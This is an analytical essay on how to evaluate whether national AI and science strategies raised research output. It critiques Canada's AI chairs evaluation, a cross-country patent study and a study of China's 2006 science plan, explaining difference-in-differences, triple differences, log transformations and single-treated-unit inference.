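ISED came closest to the right question when it surveyed the chairs and asked what would have happened without the money. Forty-two percent of respondents said their research would not have taken place, and most of the others said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. But the chairs benefit from the programme and have an interest in its renewal. Also, only 72 of the 120 chairs replied. Forty-two percent of 72 is about 30 people, so the figure for all 120 could be anywhere from 25 percent, if none of the other 48 would have agreed, to 65 percent, if all of them would have.

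It is also hard to estimate from the answers how many papers the funding added. A chair who says "this research" would not have happened may mean that she would have studied something else and published just as much. The chairs valued the freedom to change topic quickly, and such flexible funding could well change what people study more than how much they publish.

The interviews have the same weakness. ISED interviewed 38 people: its own managers, executives and board members of the organisations that received the money, chairs, and members of the strategy's advisory and programme committees. It lists no group of researchers who did not receive the money. The 2022 evaluation warned that many interviewees were involved in the programme or benefited from it, and might be too positive. Both evaluations acknowledge that other funding makes it hard to isolate the strategy's effect. The later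 one tried to address this by asking stakeholders about it in more detail, but that only added opinions from mostly the same people.

### Moving research to Canada and creating it

In the same survey, 61 percent of chair holders said they had considered a post abroad, which suggests that the programme was competing for people with real alternatives. But considering a post is not the same as being ready to take it, and leading AI researchers in any country would probably have said the same. The survey also left out researchers who turned down a chair and went abroad.

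Even if all of the 61 percent would have left, the figure would mostly be evidence about where research takes place. Suppose a Canadian chair brings a researcher who publishes eight papers a year from California to Toronto. The chair also pays for two doctoral students who would otherwise have left research, and each writes one paper a year. Canada's output then rises by ten papers a year, but the world's rises by only two. Keeping a researcher who would otherwise have moved to California has the same effect on both totals.

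Of the 105 chairs in March 2021, 55 were recruits and 50 were people the programme was trying to keep. CIFAR's *AICan*, a web page about the strategy's impact, credits the strategy with having "attracted more than 130 of the best researchers in the world". If the split is still similar, nearly half of those researchers were already in Canada.

The chairs' spending gives some idea of how much research the programme created. At one institute, chairs spent 42 percent of their money on pay and training for graduate students and 40 percent on topping up their own salaries. A higher salary mainly affects where a professor works, while money for students can add people to the field. Institute members supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017–18 and 1,431 in 2020–21, and applications far exceeded places. This is the best evidence in the Canadian record that the strategy created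 research, because money can fix a shortage of places. But some of those students would have found a place elsewhere, and the number would probably have grown anyway as AI became more popular.

It may also have become easier for Canada to keep researchers for reasons unrelated to the strategy. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply that the number was already down by about 45 percent a year earlier. If fewer people everywhere were leaving for the United States, Canada would have kept more of its researchers even without the chairs.

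### What such an evaluation is good for

Canadian law requires departments to evaluate large continuing grant programmes at least once every five years, to account for public money and to help officials decide whether to renew or change a programme. For that decision, officials need to know whether the recipients did what they had agreed to do, and what went wrong. It would be fair to judge ISED's work on how well it provided this information, and not only on its failure to measure cause and effect.

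The evaluation is useful and fairly frank on those questions. ISED found that the computing project had run one to two years late, mainly because of procurement, and that the agency running it had spent nothing in 2022–23. It also found that federal programmes were poorly coordinated and that Canada had missed its target of second place in Stanford's ranking of national AI activity. A comparison with other countries would not have uncovered the procurement problems. The delay also matters to anyone estimating the strategy's effects, because computers that had not yet arrived could not have contributed to papers published in 2022.

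These findings are weak evidence for ISED's causal claims that the strategy's funding was "foundational" for Canadian competitiveness and that the chairs programme has strengthened the research ecosystem. Both claims may be true, but ISED would have seen much the same met targets and satisfied recipients if the strategy had only moved existing research under a new name. ISED plans to evaluate Canada's AI safety institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, in 2029–30, and will face the same problem unless someone arranges a comparison in advance.

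Canada gained a third start date on June 4, 2026, when the government released a new strategy that builds on the existing institutes. Papers from the second half of 2026 onwards will reflect both old and new programmes. For evaluating the original C$125 million, only 2017 to 2021 is fairly free of the effects of later programmes, and that is short for a programme that trains doctoral students. A synthetic Canada, built from several other countries, would at least provide a comparison for those years.

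### China's growth came before its plan

China overtook the United States in AI papers before it published its national AI plan in 2017. It now publishes far more AI papers than any other country, but that lead is weak evidence that the plan worked, although China is often cited as proof that such plans do. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, counted about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Papers written entirely in China overtook those written entirely in the United States in 2014. With international collaborations included, China moved ahead in 2015.

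A plan from 2017 cannot have caused either event. It probably also had little effect on papers from 2018 and 2019, because research output lags behind policy by several years, according to Min and colleagues.

Earlier policies could still help explain China's lead in 2014. The country's 2006 science plan is a better candidate than the two large industrial programmes the government issued in 2015, which came too late and, according to Min and colleagues, contained little about AI technology. The 2017 plan could also have sped up growth that was already under way.

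How strongly Hung's figures support that last possibility depends on the starting year. China's share more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but it grew by only a quarter between 2010 and 2025. In the same data, China had already passed the United States in 2005–06 and reached 28.66 percent in 2010, before its share declined until 2016. Min and colleagues' data show a strong upward trend in the early 2010s instead of a slump. OpenAlex, the source of Hung's shares, lists authors' institutions for only about half of its AI papers, so some of the slump may reflect missing records. If so, some of the recovery after 2016 reflects more complete records, and an evaluator could mistake that improvement for an effect of the 2017 plan.

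Hung also looked for the year in which each country's trend changed most sharply. For China, India and the European Union, it was 2012. The timing alone doesn't show the cause, but separate national policies are unlikely to have changed three such different research systems in the same year. A worldwide event is a more plausible explanation, and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began to transform the field around 2012.

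### Why a Granger test does not establish cause

A Granger test is a formal way of using timing. It checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. With one year of history, a test of the United States and China would estimate

China's share this year = a + b × (China's share last year) + c × (US share last year) + error.

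If c is clearly different from zero, the US share is said to "Granger-cause" China's. Despite the name, this means only that the US share helps predict China's, just as the number of people carrying umbrellas in the morning helps predict afternoon rain without causing it.

Hung ran the test on all 12 ordered pairs of China, the United States, the European Union and India. Two results passed the usual 5 percent threshold. The US share helped to predict China's share (p = 0.017), and the European share helped to predict the US share (p = 0.039). Twelve independent tests would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one such result even if there were no real relationships. Correcting for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.4 percent, and neither result passes. Each series also has only 26 yearly values.

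More data would not solve the deeper problems. One is that a common cause can reach countries at different times. If American laboratories took up deep learning two years before Chinese ones did, the American figures would predict the Chinese ones even if neither country had influenced the other. Another is that the series are shares of one total, so some of the connection between them is arithmetic. Hung warns about this second problem and adds the more general warning that the test does not establish cause.

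None of the 12 equations includes a variable for a national strategy. They relate one country's publications to another's, so even a strong result would not show whether a government plan had worked. An evaluator could add a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when China published its plan, but because it would switch only once, the evaluator couldn't distinguish the plan's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in China around 2017. Separating these effects requires several countries that adopted strategies at different times.

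## Comparing countries that adopted early with those that adopted later or never

When governments start AI policies in different years, countries that have not yet started can serve as a comparison for those that have. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in countries without a policy from the change in countries with one. Liu and colleagues used it to find that inventors' output grew more slowly in countries with AI policies. Whether this result shows that the policies caused the slowdown depends on details of the method, which are easiest to see with Norland and Westland.

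### Subtracting one country's growth from another's

Suppose that Westland, which has no strategy, published 900 AI papers in 2017. The two countries then compare as follows:

| | 2017 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland (strategy from 2018) | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Westland (no strategy) | 900 | 1,500 | +600 |
| Gap | 100 | 500 | +400 |

Norland's growth of 1,000 papers includes growth that would have happened anyway, and its 500-paper lead over Westland in 2025 includes a lead of 100 that it already had. Subtracting Westland's change from Norland's corrects for both and gives an estimate of +400 papers.

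This estimate is right only if Norland would also have gained 600 papers without its strategy, as Westland did. Evaluators call this the parallel trends assumption. The two countries can differ in size or wealth, because a constant difference between them cancels out, but a difference in growth biases the estimate. If Norland's universities were already expanding faster and would have added 800 papers anyway, the strategy added only 200, and the estimate is twice the true effect.

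With many countries and years, evaluators usually make the same calculation with a regression:

papers = country effect + year effect + β × strategy + error.

The country effect is a fixed level for each country, and the year effect is a change that all countries share in a given year. "Strategy" is 1 if the country has a strategy that year and 0 if not. In the example, the country effects are 1,000 for Norland and 900 for Westland, and the year effect for 2025 is 600. Norland's country effect and the year effect add up to a prediction of 1,600 papers for Norland in 2025. It published 2,000, so β is 400.

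The year effects remove worldwide growth in AI research only to the extent that it was the same in every country. If deep learning helped countries with large technology companies more than others, the extra growth stays in the estimate.

### Papers or percentages

"The same growth" can mean the same number of extra papers or the same percentage increase, and the choice between them can reverse the result. Suppose the only country available for comparison is Southland, a larger country without a strategy, whose output rose from 4,000 papers to 7,000.

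| What Norland would have matched without a strategy | Norland's papers in 2025 without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Southland's gain of 3,000 papers | 4,000 | −2,000 |
| Southland's growth of 75 percent | 1,750 | +250 |

The strategy appears to have greatly reduced output when the countries are compared by the number of papers they added, but to have raised it by about 14 percent when they are compared by growth rate, because Norland's papers doubled while Southland's rose by 75 percent. Parallel trends cannot hold on both scales when the countries start at different levels and output is growing.

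Growth rates are more believable here, since nobody would expect Norland to quadruple its output just because a country four times its size added 3,000 papers. They are less reliable for very small countries, where going from 10 papers to 30 counts as tripling. An evaluator can check which scale fitted better before the strategy, and should choose one before looking at the result. If both countries' output grew by 25 percent between 2013 and 2017, percentages are the better choice.

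Liu and colleagues compare growth in percentage terms, using a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. A coefficient of β corresponds to a proportional change of eᵝ − 1, so an estimate of −0.095 is a fall of about 9 percent.

### Looking at the years before and after

An event study replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each year before and after the policy began. Each estimate is relative to the last year before the policy. If the treated and comparison countries were growing similarly before the policy, the estimates for those earlier years should be close to zero.

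Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, an earlier draft of the same study, give these estimates for AI patents per inventor. Converted to percentages, they are:

| Year relative to the country's first AI policy | Patents per inventor, relative to comparison countries |
|---|---|
| Three or more years before | −1% |
| Two years before | −1% |
| One year before | 0 (baseline) |
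| Year the policy began | −3% |
| One year after | −8% |
| Two years after | −12% |
| Three or more years after | −15% |

On an event-study plot, this would be a flat line followed by a steady decline. Evaluators hope for this pattern because it makes a long-running difference in growth an unlikely explanation.

Flat earlier trends do not prove parallel trends later, because any other change that reached the treated countries at about the same time would produce the same plot. The earlier estimates can also be too imprecise to reveal a sizeable difference in earlier growth. For citations to AI patents, the margin of error around the estimate for three or more years before the policy runs from about 20 percent below the baseline to 16 percent above it.

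### When countries start in different years

The ordinary regression can badly misestimate the effect of strategies when countries adopt them at different times. Suppose two countries, Earlyland and Lateland, would each publish 1,000 papers a year without a strategy. Earlyland adopts one in 2018 and Lateland in 2022. Both strategies increase output, and their effects grow over time.

| | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
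|---|---|---|---|
| Earlyland (strategy from 2018) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Lateland (strategy from 2022) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Between 2017 and 2021, Earlyland gained 100 papers and Lateland gained none, so the estimate is +100, which is correct. Between 2021 and 2025, Lateland gained 100 papers from its new strategy, while Earlyland gained another 300 from its old one. Using Earlyland as the comparison gives 100 − 300 = −200. The regression on these six numbers averages the two results to −50, although neither strategy reduced research.

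The mistake is to use a country that already has a strategy as the comparison for one that is just starting. This would be harmless if each strategy had its full effect immediately, because Earlyland's output would then stay level after 2021. But research programmes rarely take full effect that quickly, since new doctoral students take years to publish.

A stacked difference-in-differences avoids the problem by building a separate dataset for each year in which countries adopted a strategy. Each dataset contains that year's adopters, plus countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. The evaluator then combines the datasets and runs one regression, with separate country and year effects for each dataset.

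The Callaway–Sant'Anna method, named after the two econometricians who proposed it, estimates a separate effect for each starting group in each later year:

effect = change in the group since the year before it started − change over the same years in countries that still had no policy.

The evaluator then has to choose weights for averaging these effects, and the choice can change the result a lot. In their earlier draft, Liu and colleagues averaged the effects on citations in three ways and got −0.18, −0.28 and −0.39 on a logarithmic scale.

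Both methods require countries without a strategy. In the example, no such country remains after 2022, so neither method can estimate the effect of Lateland's strategy.

### AI patents in 42 countries

Liu and colleagues use a stacked design and follow individual inventors through patents filed from 2006 to 2019. They assign inventors to countries by home address and count a country as treated from the year of its first national policy related to AI. The regression includes a fixed effect for each inventor, which accounts for lasting differences in ability or working conditions.

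Many of the policies are much narrower than a national AI strategy. Canada's first policy is a 2016 directive on automated decision-making, Germany's is a 2015 strategy for automated driving, and Norway's is a 2017 law on testing self-driving vehicles. The results therefore describe what happened after governments adopted their first AI policy of almost any kind, and relate only loosely to research programmes like Canada's C$125 million strategy.

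The earlier draft may also explain why the two policy counts, 120 and 188, conflict. In it, Liu and colleagues first say that the 188 policies run to 2022, so the extra 68 may date from after 2019. But later in that draft they give 2011 to 2019 as the period for the same 188, and a table of policies by country in the latest draft adds up to 257. Someone should check the list, though an error would affect the main estimates only if it changed the date of a country's first policy.

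After a country's first policy, and relative to comparison countries:

- AI patents per inventor fell by about 9 percent, with a margin of error from 2 to 15 percent.
- Citation-weighted patents, which count each patent once plus once for every citation it receives, fell by 37.5 percent.
- Average citations per patent fell by 30 percent.
- The share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 26 percent.

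The two citation results are much less certain than the first. The margin of error for the 37.5 percent fall runs from a 61 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.

Liu and colleagues count a patent as novel if nobody filed a highly similar one in the same year, and they measure similarity with numerical representations of each patent's text. They conclude that AI policies encouraged inventors to take on riskier projects, which fail more often and take longer, so output falls before it recovers.

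Several of their checks support the basic result. The fall in patents per inventor stays at about 9 percent when the United States and China are excluded. They also looked at military AI patents, in case governments were keeping more inventions secret, and found no significant change.

Another check repeated the analysis up to 1,000 times with randomly assigned start dates. About 3 percent of the runs produced a significant fall comparable to the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The check cannot rule out selection, because governments choose real start dates partly because of their countries' circumstances, which random dates ignore.

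### Did the policies cause the fall?

The most serious problem is with the study's placebo test. If AI policies caused the fall, non-AI patents should have changed much less than AI patents. In the study's table, the estimates for the two are about the same size, although Liu and colleagues describe those for non-AI patents as "much smaller in magnitude".

| Change after a country's first AI policy | AI patents | Non-AI patents |
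|---|---|---|
| Patents per inventor | −9% | −9% |
| Citation-weighted patents | −38% | −33% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% | −36% |

The non-AI estimates are less precise, which is why they are not statistically significant. The estimated fall is 9 percent for both AI and non-AI research, so the difference in significance is not evidence that the two falls differ. A triple difference, which subtracts one from the other, would be close to zero.

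Liu and colleagues suggest that a decline in AI could have spread to other fields that build on it. Some of that may have happened, but their non-AI sample is more than five times as large as the AI sample, and it is hard to see how a slowdown in AI could quickly cause an equally steep one across so much other technology. More likely, something slowed patenting in general in these countries.

The placebo test gives a better result with the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, which Liu and colleagues used in the earlier draft. Citations to non-AI patents fell about a third as much as citations to AI patents, so part of the fall for AI patents may be specific to AI.

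The 9 percent fall in the number of patents disappears under the same method. In the latest draft, the method's estimate for AI patents per inventor is zero to three decimal places, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as showing a decline in both quantity and quality. The method requires logarithms, but this does not explain the change, since a stacked regression using logarithms still gives a fall of about 6 percent. The sample may be part of the reason, because the analysis that gives the zero estimate uses fewer than a quarter of the yearly records in the full dataset.

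Economic growth also seems to affect these estimates. When Liu and colleagues account for national income per person, the fall in citation-weighted patents shrinks from 37.5 to about 18 percent, and the fall in patents per inventor from 9 to 6 percent. Countries that adopted policies early may have been growing more slowly than the comparison countries for reasons unrelated to AI.

The fall also began quickly. In the earlier draft, Liu and colleagues estimate that an AI patent takes an average of 971 days to develop, measured from the filing of the newest patent it cites. Most patents filed in the year a policy began, or the year after, would therefore come from projects already under way. A general slowdown in patenting fits this timing more easily, although inventors could have dropped quick, routine projects as soon as a policy was announced.

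Liu and colleagues doubt that governments were reacting to a slump, partly because governments act too slowly to time a policy to a downturn. This argument is weakened by their own national totals, in which countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling relative to others were more likely to adopt a policy. After adoption, the number of inventors fell by 25 percent and total AI patents by 23 percent, relative to other countries. Liu and colleagues accept that the policies did not cause the fall in inventors, which is large enough to account for the whole fall in patents.

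### Riskier research or just fewer patents?

The fall in citations is also hard to explain by a shift to riskier work. Liu and colleagues find that novel patents are more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. On average they receive more citations than other patents, so a shift towards them should raise the average slightly. Even if the extra novel patents had received no citations, a shift of 2.8 percentage points would lower the average by only about 3 percent, compared with the reported fall of 30 percent.

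The measure may capture only part of a broader move towards exploratory research. Failed projects rarely lead to a patent, so inventors could have taken many more risks than patent data show. Such risk-taking could explain a fall in the number of patents, but we can't test this with patent data alone.

The rise in novelty could also have a simpler explanation. Companies often file several similar patents on related parts of one invention. If they cut back for any reason and file one where they used to file three, the remaining patent has fewer close matches that year and is more likely to count as novel. The share of patents counted as novel would then rise even if no company took more risks.

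The country results offer another way to test the explanation. Liu and colleagues report separate estimates for 25 countries, which divide as follows, ignoring statistical significance:

| | Patents per inventor rose | Patents per inventor fell |
|---|---|---|
| Novel share rose | 1 (China) | 10, including Japan and the United States |
| Novel share fell | 5, including Brazil and India | 9, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom |

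If inventors were trading quantity for novelty, countries should fall in the top right or bottom left of the chart. Fifteen of the 25 do. Liu and colleagues point to a correlation of −0.41 between the changes in novelty and in patents, but it weakens to about −0.24 without Argentina and Brazil. Both countries adopted their first policy in 2018, which leaves only one later year of data, and Argentina filed 456 AI patents in the whole period.

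Regulation has been suggested as the reason patents and the novel share both fell in some countries. Policies that set rules or guidance preceded an 8 percent fall in patents and a fall of 2.3 points in the novel share. Financial support preceded a 9 percent fall in patents but a rise of 2.4 points in the novel share. But these estimates come from separate regressions, and governments often introduce grants and guidance together, so a regression that includes only guidance can't separate its effect from that of grants.

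The two drafts present these results very differently, even though their main estimates for patents and citations are identical. The earlier draft leads with the fall in productivity, calls it counterintuitive, and suggests that governments may have funded the wrong projects. The latest draft leads with the rise in novelty and describes the policies as effective.

The change is clearest in how Liu and colleagues treat American grants. In the earlier draft, they found that government-funded AI patents had once been six percentage points more likely than others to reach the top 10 percent by citations, but were only one point more likely after 2011. They took this as a sign that the government had become worse at choosing projects. In the latest draft, they look only at 2011 to 2019, when funded patents were less likely to reach the top 1 percent. They take this as a sign that the government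 was supporting work that private investors would avoid. That may be true, but the results would also be weak if the government had chosen projects badly.

### The recovery after eight years

Liu and colleagues describe the long-run pattern as a J-curve, in which output first drops and later rises above its old level. By the eighth year after a country's first policy, patents in the top 1 percent by citations had risen significantly relative to comparison countries. Total patents had recovered least and were still lower.

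The data end in 2019, so only a country that started by 2011 can have data for the eighth year after its start. Based on the start dates listed for 25 countries, few have data for the later years.

| Years after the first policy | Countries with data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 (the United States) |

The average can rise simply because countries with poor results drop out of it. After year four, for example, it no longer includes the United Kingdom, where patents per inventor fell by an estimated 14 percent.

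The year-eight result therefore comes from the United States alone, which is not enough to establish a J-curve, though one may well exist. The result also depends on treating a 2011 robotics programme as the country's first AI policy. By then, few suitable countries were left for comparison. At most 17 of the 42 countries still had no policy at the end of 2018, and about 70 percent of those countries' AI patents came from Taiwan and Israel. American companies were also investing heavily in deep learning during these years, which could have produced more top patents even without the robotics programme.

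### From patents to papers

Liu and colleagues found that patents per inventor fell 13 percent after the introduction of policies aimed at research and education institutes. Even if well established, this fall would not show that AI policies reduced research, because companies file many of the patents while university researchers mostly publish papers. Papers could have risen while patents fell if public money drew people out of company laboratories or encouraged them to publish openly.

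Studies that follow individual inventors also miss new entrants. They compare each person's output before and after the policy, so they leave out anyone who filed a first patent after it began. If Norland's strategy trained 500 new researchers who each wrote two papers a year, such a study would miss 1,000 papers a year. Training and recruiting people are among the main purposes of national AI strategies, so this omission could hide much of their effect.

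The dataset also appears to leave out years in which an inventor filed no AI patents. At least three-quarters of the yearly records show one or more patents, and Liu and colleagues take the logarithm of the patent count without adding one, which would be impossible if any count were zero. On average, inventors appear in fewer than two of the 14 years. If so, the 9 percent fall covers only years in which inventors filed AI patents, and someone who went from filing every year to filing every third year would show no decline.

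The period after adoption is also short. Thirteen of the 25 countries with listed dates adopted their strategies in 2017 or 2018, which leaves one or two full years of data after the adoption year. Canada's 2017 strategy could hardly have produced many new doctorates by 2019, let alone patents by the people who earned them.

Research on other industries gives some reason to doubt that AI policies had a large effect in either direction. Baquié, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Innovation*, studied industrial policies around the world and found no average increase in domestic patent applications over four years. Policies aimed at new industries and low-carbon technologies were exceptions, and AI might resemble the first group. To deal with selection, they used the fact that governments often adopt policies in retaliation for those of other countries. Such policies are less likely to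 reflect how promising the industry already was at home. An evaluator of AI strategies could try the same approach if the foreign policies did not affect domestic research in some other way.

Some of the data for a similar study of papers already exist. In the earlier draft, Liu and colleagues list the number of AI publications for each country from 2006 to 2019, including about 1.2 million for China and 735,000 for the United States. Neither draft uses these counts to estimate the effect of a policy. An evaluator could combine the counts with the dates when research funding actually began, extend the data to 2022, and analyse national totals so that papers by new researchers are included. Repeating the analysis for fields the strategies did not target would show whether any change was specific to AI.

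Such a study would still have too few comparison countries, since most countries with large research systems had a strategy by the end of 2020. For later years, fields that a government did not target may be a better comparison than countries that never had a strategy.

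## Comparing targeted with untargeted fields, as in China's 2006 science plan

A country that adopts an AI strategy may also be expanding its universities, and a comparison with other countries cannot separate the two effects. But a general expansion should also raise output in fields that the strategy does not target, such as geology. A triple difference uses those fields to estimate how much of the extra growth in AI research would have happened without the strategy. *The rise of China in academic research*, a European Central Bank working paper by Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, uses this method and attributes a 26 percent rise in research in the targeted fields to China's 2006 science plan.

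### Subtracting the growth of other fields

Norland gained 400 more AI papers than Westland between 2017 and 2025. Suppose geologists in the two countries published as follows.

| | 2017 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland, AI | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Westland, AI | 900 | 1,500 | +600 |
| Norland, geology | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
| Westland, geology | 900 | 1,200 | +300 |

Norland also gained 200 more geology papers than Westland, although its strategy offered geologists nothing. If the cause of that extra growth added 200 AI papers as well, the strategy accounts for only the other 200:

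effect = (Norland's AI change − Westland's AI change) − (Norland's geology change − Westland's geology change)

= (1,000 − 600) − (500 − 300) = 200.

A bigger university budget in Norland cancels out if it raises research output equally in AI and geology. A worldwide boom in AI also cancels out if it raises AI output equally in both countries. In a regression, evaluators get the same result by including a separate effect for each country in each year, each field in each year, and each field in each country.

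This comparison does not require parallel trends in either field. Olden and Møen (2020) show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that subtracting one biased difference-in-differences estimate from another gives an unbiased result if both have the same bias. So even if Norland's AI research would have outgrown Westland's without a strategy, the estimate is unbiased as long as Norland's geology research outgrew Westland's by the same amount.

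The method comes from labour economics. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, trace it to Jonathan Gruber's 1994 study of American states that required health insurance to cover maternity care. Gruber compared women of childbearing age with other workers in the same states, then made the same comparison in states without the rule.

A triple difference does not remove other changes that affect only AI in Norland. If a large company opens an AI laboratory in Norland's capital, the extra papers look like an effect of the strategy.

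Researchers who change fields cause a different error. Suppose the strategy persuades some geologists to switch to AI, so that Norland gains 50 AI papers and loses 50 geology papers. Its total output stays the same, but the triple difference rises by 100.

The strategy could also help geologists, for example by paying for shared computers, and the estimate would then be too low. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, found this kind of spillover in a special economic zone in southern Italy that gave tax credits to firms in chosen industries. Employment rose by about 6.8 percent in those firms and by 3.8 percent in other industries in the zone. A standard triple difference would subtract the second increase from the first.

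### The plan and the 40 journals

China's government launched its 15-year science plan in January 2006. It aimed to raise research and development spending from 1.34 percent of national income in 2005 to 2.5 percent by 2020 (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006, *China's 15-year science and technology plan*). The plan also set up four large science programmes, on proteins, quantum research, nanotechnology and reproductive biology.

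Cozariuc and colleagues counted 327,628 articles in 40 leading journals from 2000 to 2022. They treated physics, chemistry, biology and medicine as targeted fields, and mathematics and economics as the comparison. They divided the credit for each article among its authors' countries, using only the first institution each author listed. Their main regressions compare China with 156 other places, counting the European Union as one.

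They report that after 2006:

- Articles per head in China rose by 17 percent relative to the rest of the world, across all six fields.
- Articles per head in the targeted fields rose by 26 percent relative to the untargeted ones.
- This second gap widened over time and reached about 85 percent in 2022.

Mathematics is a doubtful comparison field because the plan included it. *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, issued by China's State Council, lists "core mathematics and its application in cross-disciplines" as one of eight frontier issues for basic research. If mathematicians received money under the plan, the gap between mathematics and the targeted fields understates the plan's effect.

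### Why 26 percent is not the growth in papers

The percentages depend on how the study handles zeros. Evaluators often compare growth rates by taking the logarithm of a count, but zero has no logarithm, and at least half of the study's records, each covering one country, field and year, show no articles. Cozariuc and colleagues therefore added one to the number of articles per million people before taking the logarithm.

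Adding one makes little difference to a country with 50 articles per million people, but China had far fewer than one in most fields. Suppose a country of 1.4 billion people doubles its output from 70 articles to 140. The apparent increase depends on the unit:

| Unit | Before | After | Apparent increase after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per thousand people | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.005% |
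| Articles per million people | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4.8% |
| Articles per billion people | 50 | 100 | 98% |

Output doubled in every row. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a policy changes how often the outcome is zero, an evaluator can get an estimate of any size by changing the outcome's unit. They also took ten published economics studies that used a similar transformation, multiplied the outcome by 100, and reran the analysis. In five, the estimate changed by more than its original size.

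For numbers as small as China's, the logarithm of one plus *x* is close to *x*, so the regression mostly compares how many articles per million each field added. Fields with large journals can add far more. The nine mathematics journals together published at most about 430 articles a year on average. If researchers in China had written all of them, the outcome for mathematics would have reached only about 0.27, less than half the 0.61 gap that the study estimates for 2022. Chinese mathematics therefore could not have kept up with chemistry on this measure under any government policy.

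China's share of articles in each field gives a clearer picture.

| Field | Share in 2000–2005 | Share in 2017–2022 | Gain in percentage points | Later share ÷ earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (targeted) | 2.4% | 36.4% | 33.9 | 15 |
| Physics (targeted) | 2.1% | 23.5% | 21.3 | 11 |
| Biology (targeted) | 0.8% | 11.9% | 11.1 | 15 |
| Medicine (targeted) | 0.3% | 4.4% | 4.1 | 14 |
| Mathematics | 1.2% | 5.3% | 4.2 | 5 |
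| Economics | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 8 |

Chemistry's share rose by about 22 times as many percentage points as economics' share, but its growth relative to its starting level was less than twice that of economics. Medicine and mathematics gained about the same number of percentage points, but medicine's share grew 14-fold and mathematics' only fivefold.

Poisson regression handles zeros without adding anything to the data, and Chen and Roth suggest it for estimating a percentage effect. Cozariuc and colleagues include a Poisson regression as a check. It implies that after 2006, China's output in the targeted fields was about 2.5 times what it would have been if those fields had grown only as much as the untargeted ones, after allowing for worldwide trends. That is a much larger proportional difference than 26 percent. Cozariuc and colleagues also use another transformation, the inverse hyperbolic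 sine, as a safeguard, but Chen and Roth show that it depends on units in the same way.

The result for citations changes too. In the main analysis, citations in the targeted fields rose by 256 percent relative to the untargeted ones, and articles by 26 percent. With Poisson regression, the increases are 65 percent for citations and 145 percent for articles. Citations appeared to grow faster than articles in the main analysis because citations per person are larger numbers, so adding one distorts them less.

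The small numbers also weaken the study's test for spillovers. Cozariuc and colleagues looked at mathematics and economics alone, found an increase of 0.3 percent after 2006, and concluded that the plan had no substantial effect on them. But if the mathematics journals stayed the same size, China's rise from 1.2 to 5.3 percent of their articles was an increase from 5 to roughly 23 articles a year. The study's measure would show this more than fourfold increase as growth of about 1 percent, so the test would have missed all but a very large spillover.

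### Flat before 2006, steep afterwards

The study's year-by-year estimates show little difference between targeted and untargeted fields before 2006 and a widening gap afterwards. Cozariuc and colleagues take the small early differences as support for their method, but steady growth can produce the same pattern.

Suppose a country of 1.4 billion people published 40 chemistry articles in 2000, and its output grew by 20 percent every year. It would publish about 100 articles in 2005 and 2,200 in 2022. The study's measure would rise by 0.04 in the first five years and by 0.88 in the next 17. A plot would show a nearly flat line and then a steep climb, although the growth rate never changed and no plan had any effect.

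China's research system was already growing quickly before the 2006 plan. Cao and colleagues show that research spending, the number of scientists and student enrolments had all been rising since 1998. Year-by-year Poisson estimates would show whether the targeted fields were already growing faster in percentage terms before 2006, but the study gives only an average for the whole period after the plan began.

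The estimates also depend on the comparison countries. Most of the 156 places publish almost nothing in these journals, so nearly any growth in China exceeds theirs. When Cozariuc and colleagues compare China with the European Union alone, the overall increase falls from 17 percent to less than 1 percent, and the increase for targeted fields falls from 26 to 8 percent. Against the United States alone, the increases are 10 percent overall and 18 percent for targeted fields.

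### How certain can one treated country be?

The study's error estimates are far too small. It gives the 26 percent estimate a margin of error of about two percentage points on either side. It reports standard errors of 0.000 for the comparisons with the United States alone and the European Union alone, which would mean that chance had almost no influence on those results.

The study calculates its standard errors by country, which is normally sensible. The calculation uses how far each country's output departs from what the regression predicts. But China is the only treated country, so one coefficient applies to China alone, and the regression sets it to match China's average change exactly. This leaves no departure for China, so the standard errors are calculated as if China's output hardly varied by chance.

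With only two countries, the regression matches both of their average changes exactly. The standard error is then zero however erratic the data are.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no true effect. A test that should have produced a false positive 5 percent of the time produced one 84 percent of the time. With five treated units, the rate was 15 percent. They advise researchers not to report clustered standard errors when only one unit is treated.

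A better method, named after the economists Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber, uses the untreated countries to estimate how much output varies by chance. The evaluator measures how far each country's change in output departed from the average. If eight of the 156 comparison countries departed by at least as much as China did, the p-value is 8/156, or about 5 percent.

A permutation test runs a placebo test on every comparison country and ranks the real estimate for China among the results. With *N* comparison countries, the smallest possible p-value is

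1 / (*N* + 1).

The p-value can be as low as 0.6 percent with 156 comparison countries, but no lower than 50 percent with only the United States. A comparison of two countries therefore cannot be statistically significant by this test, however large the difference.

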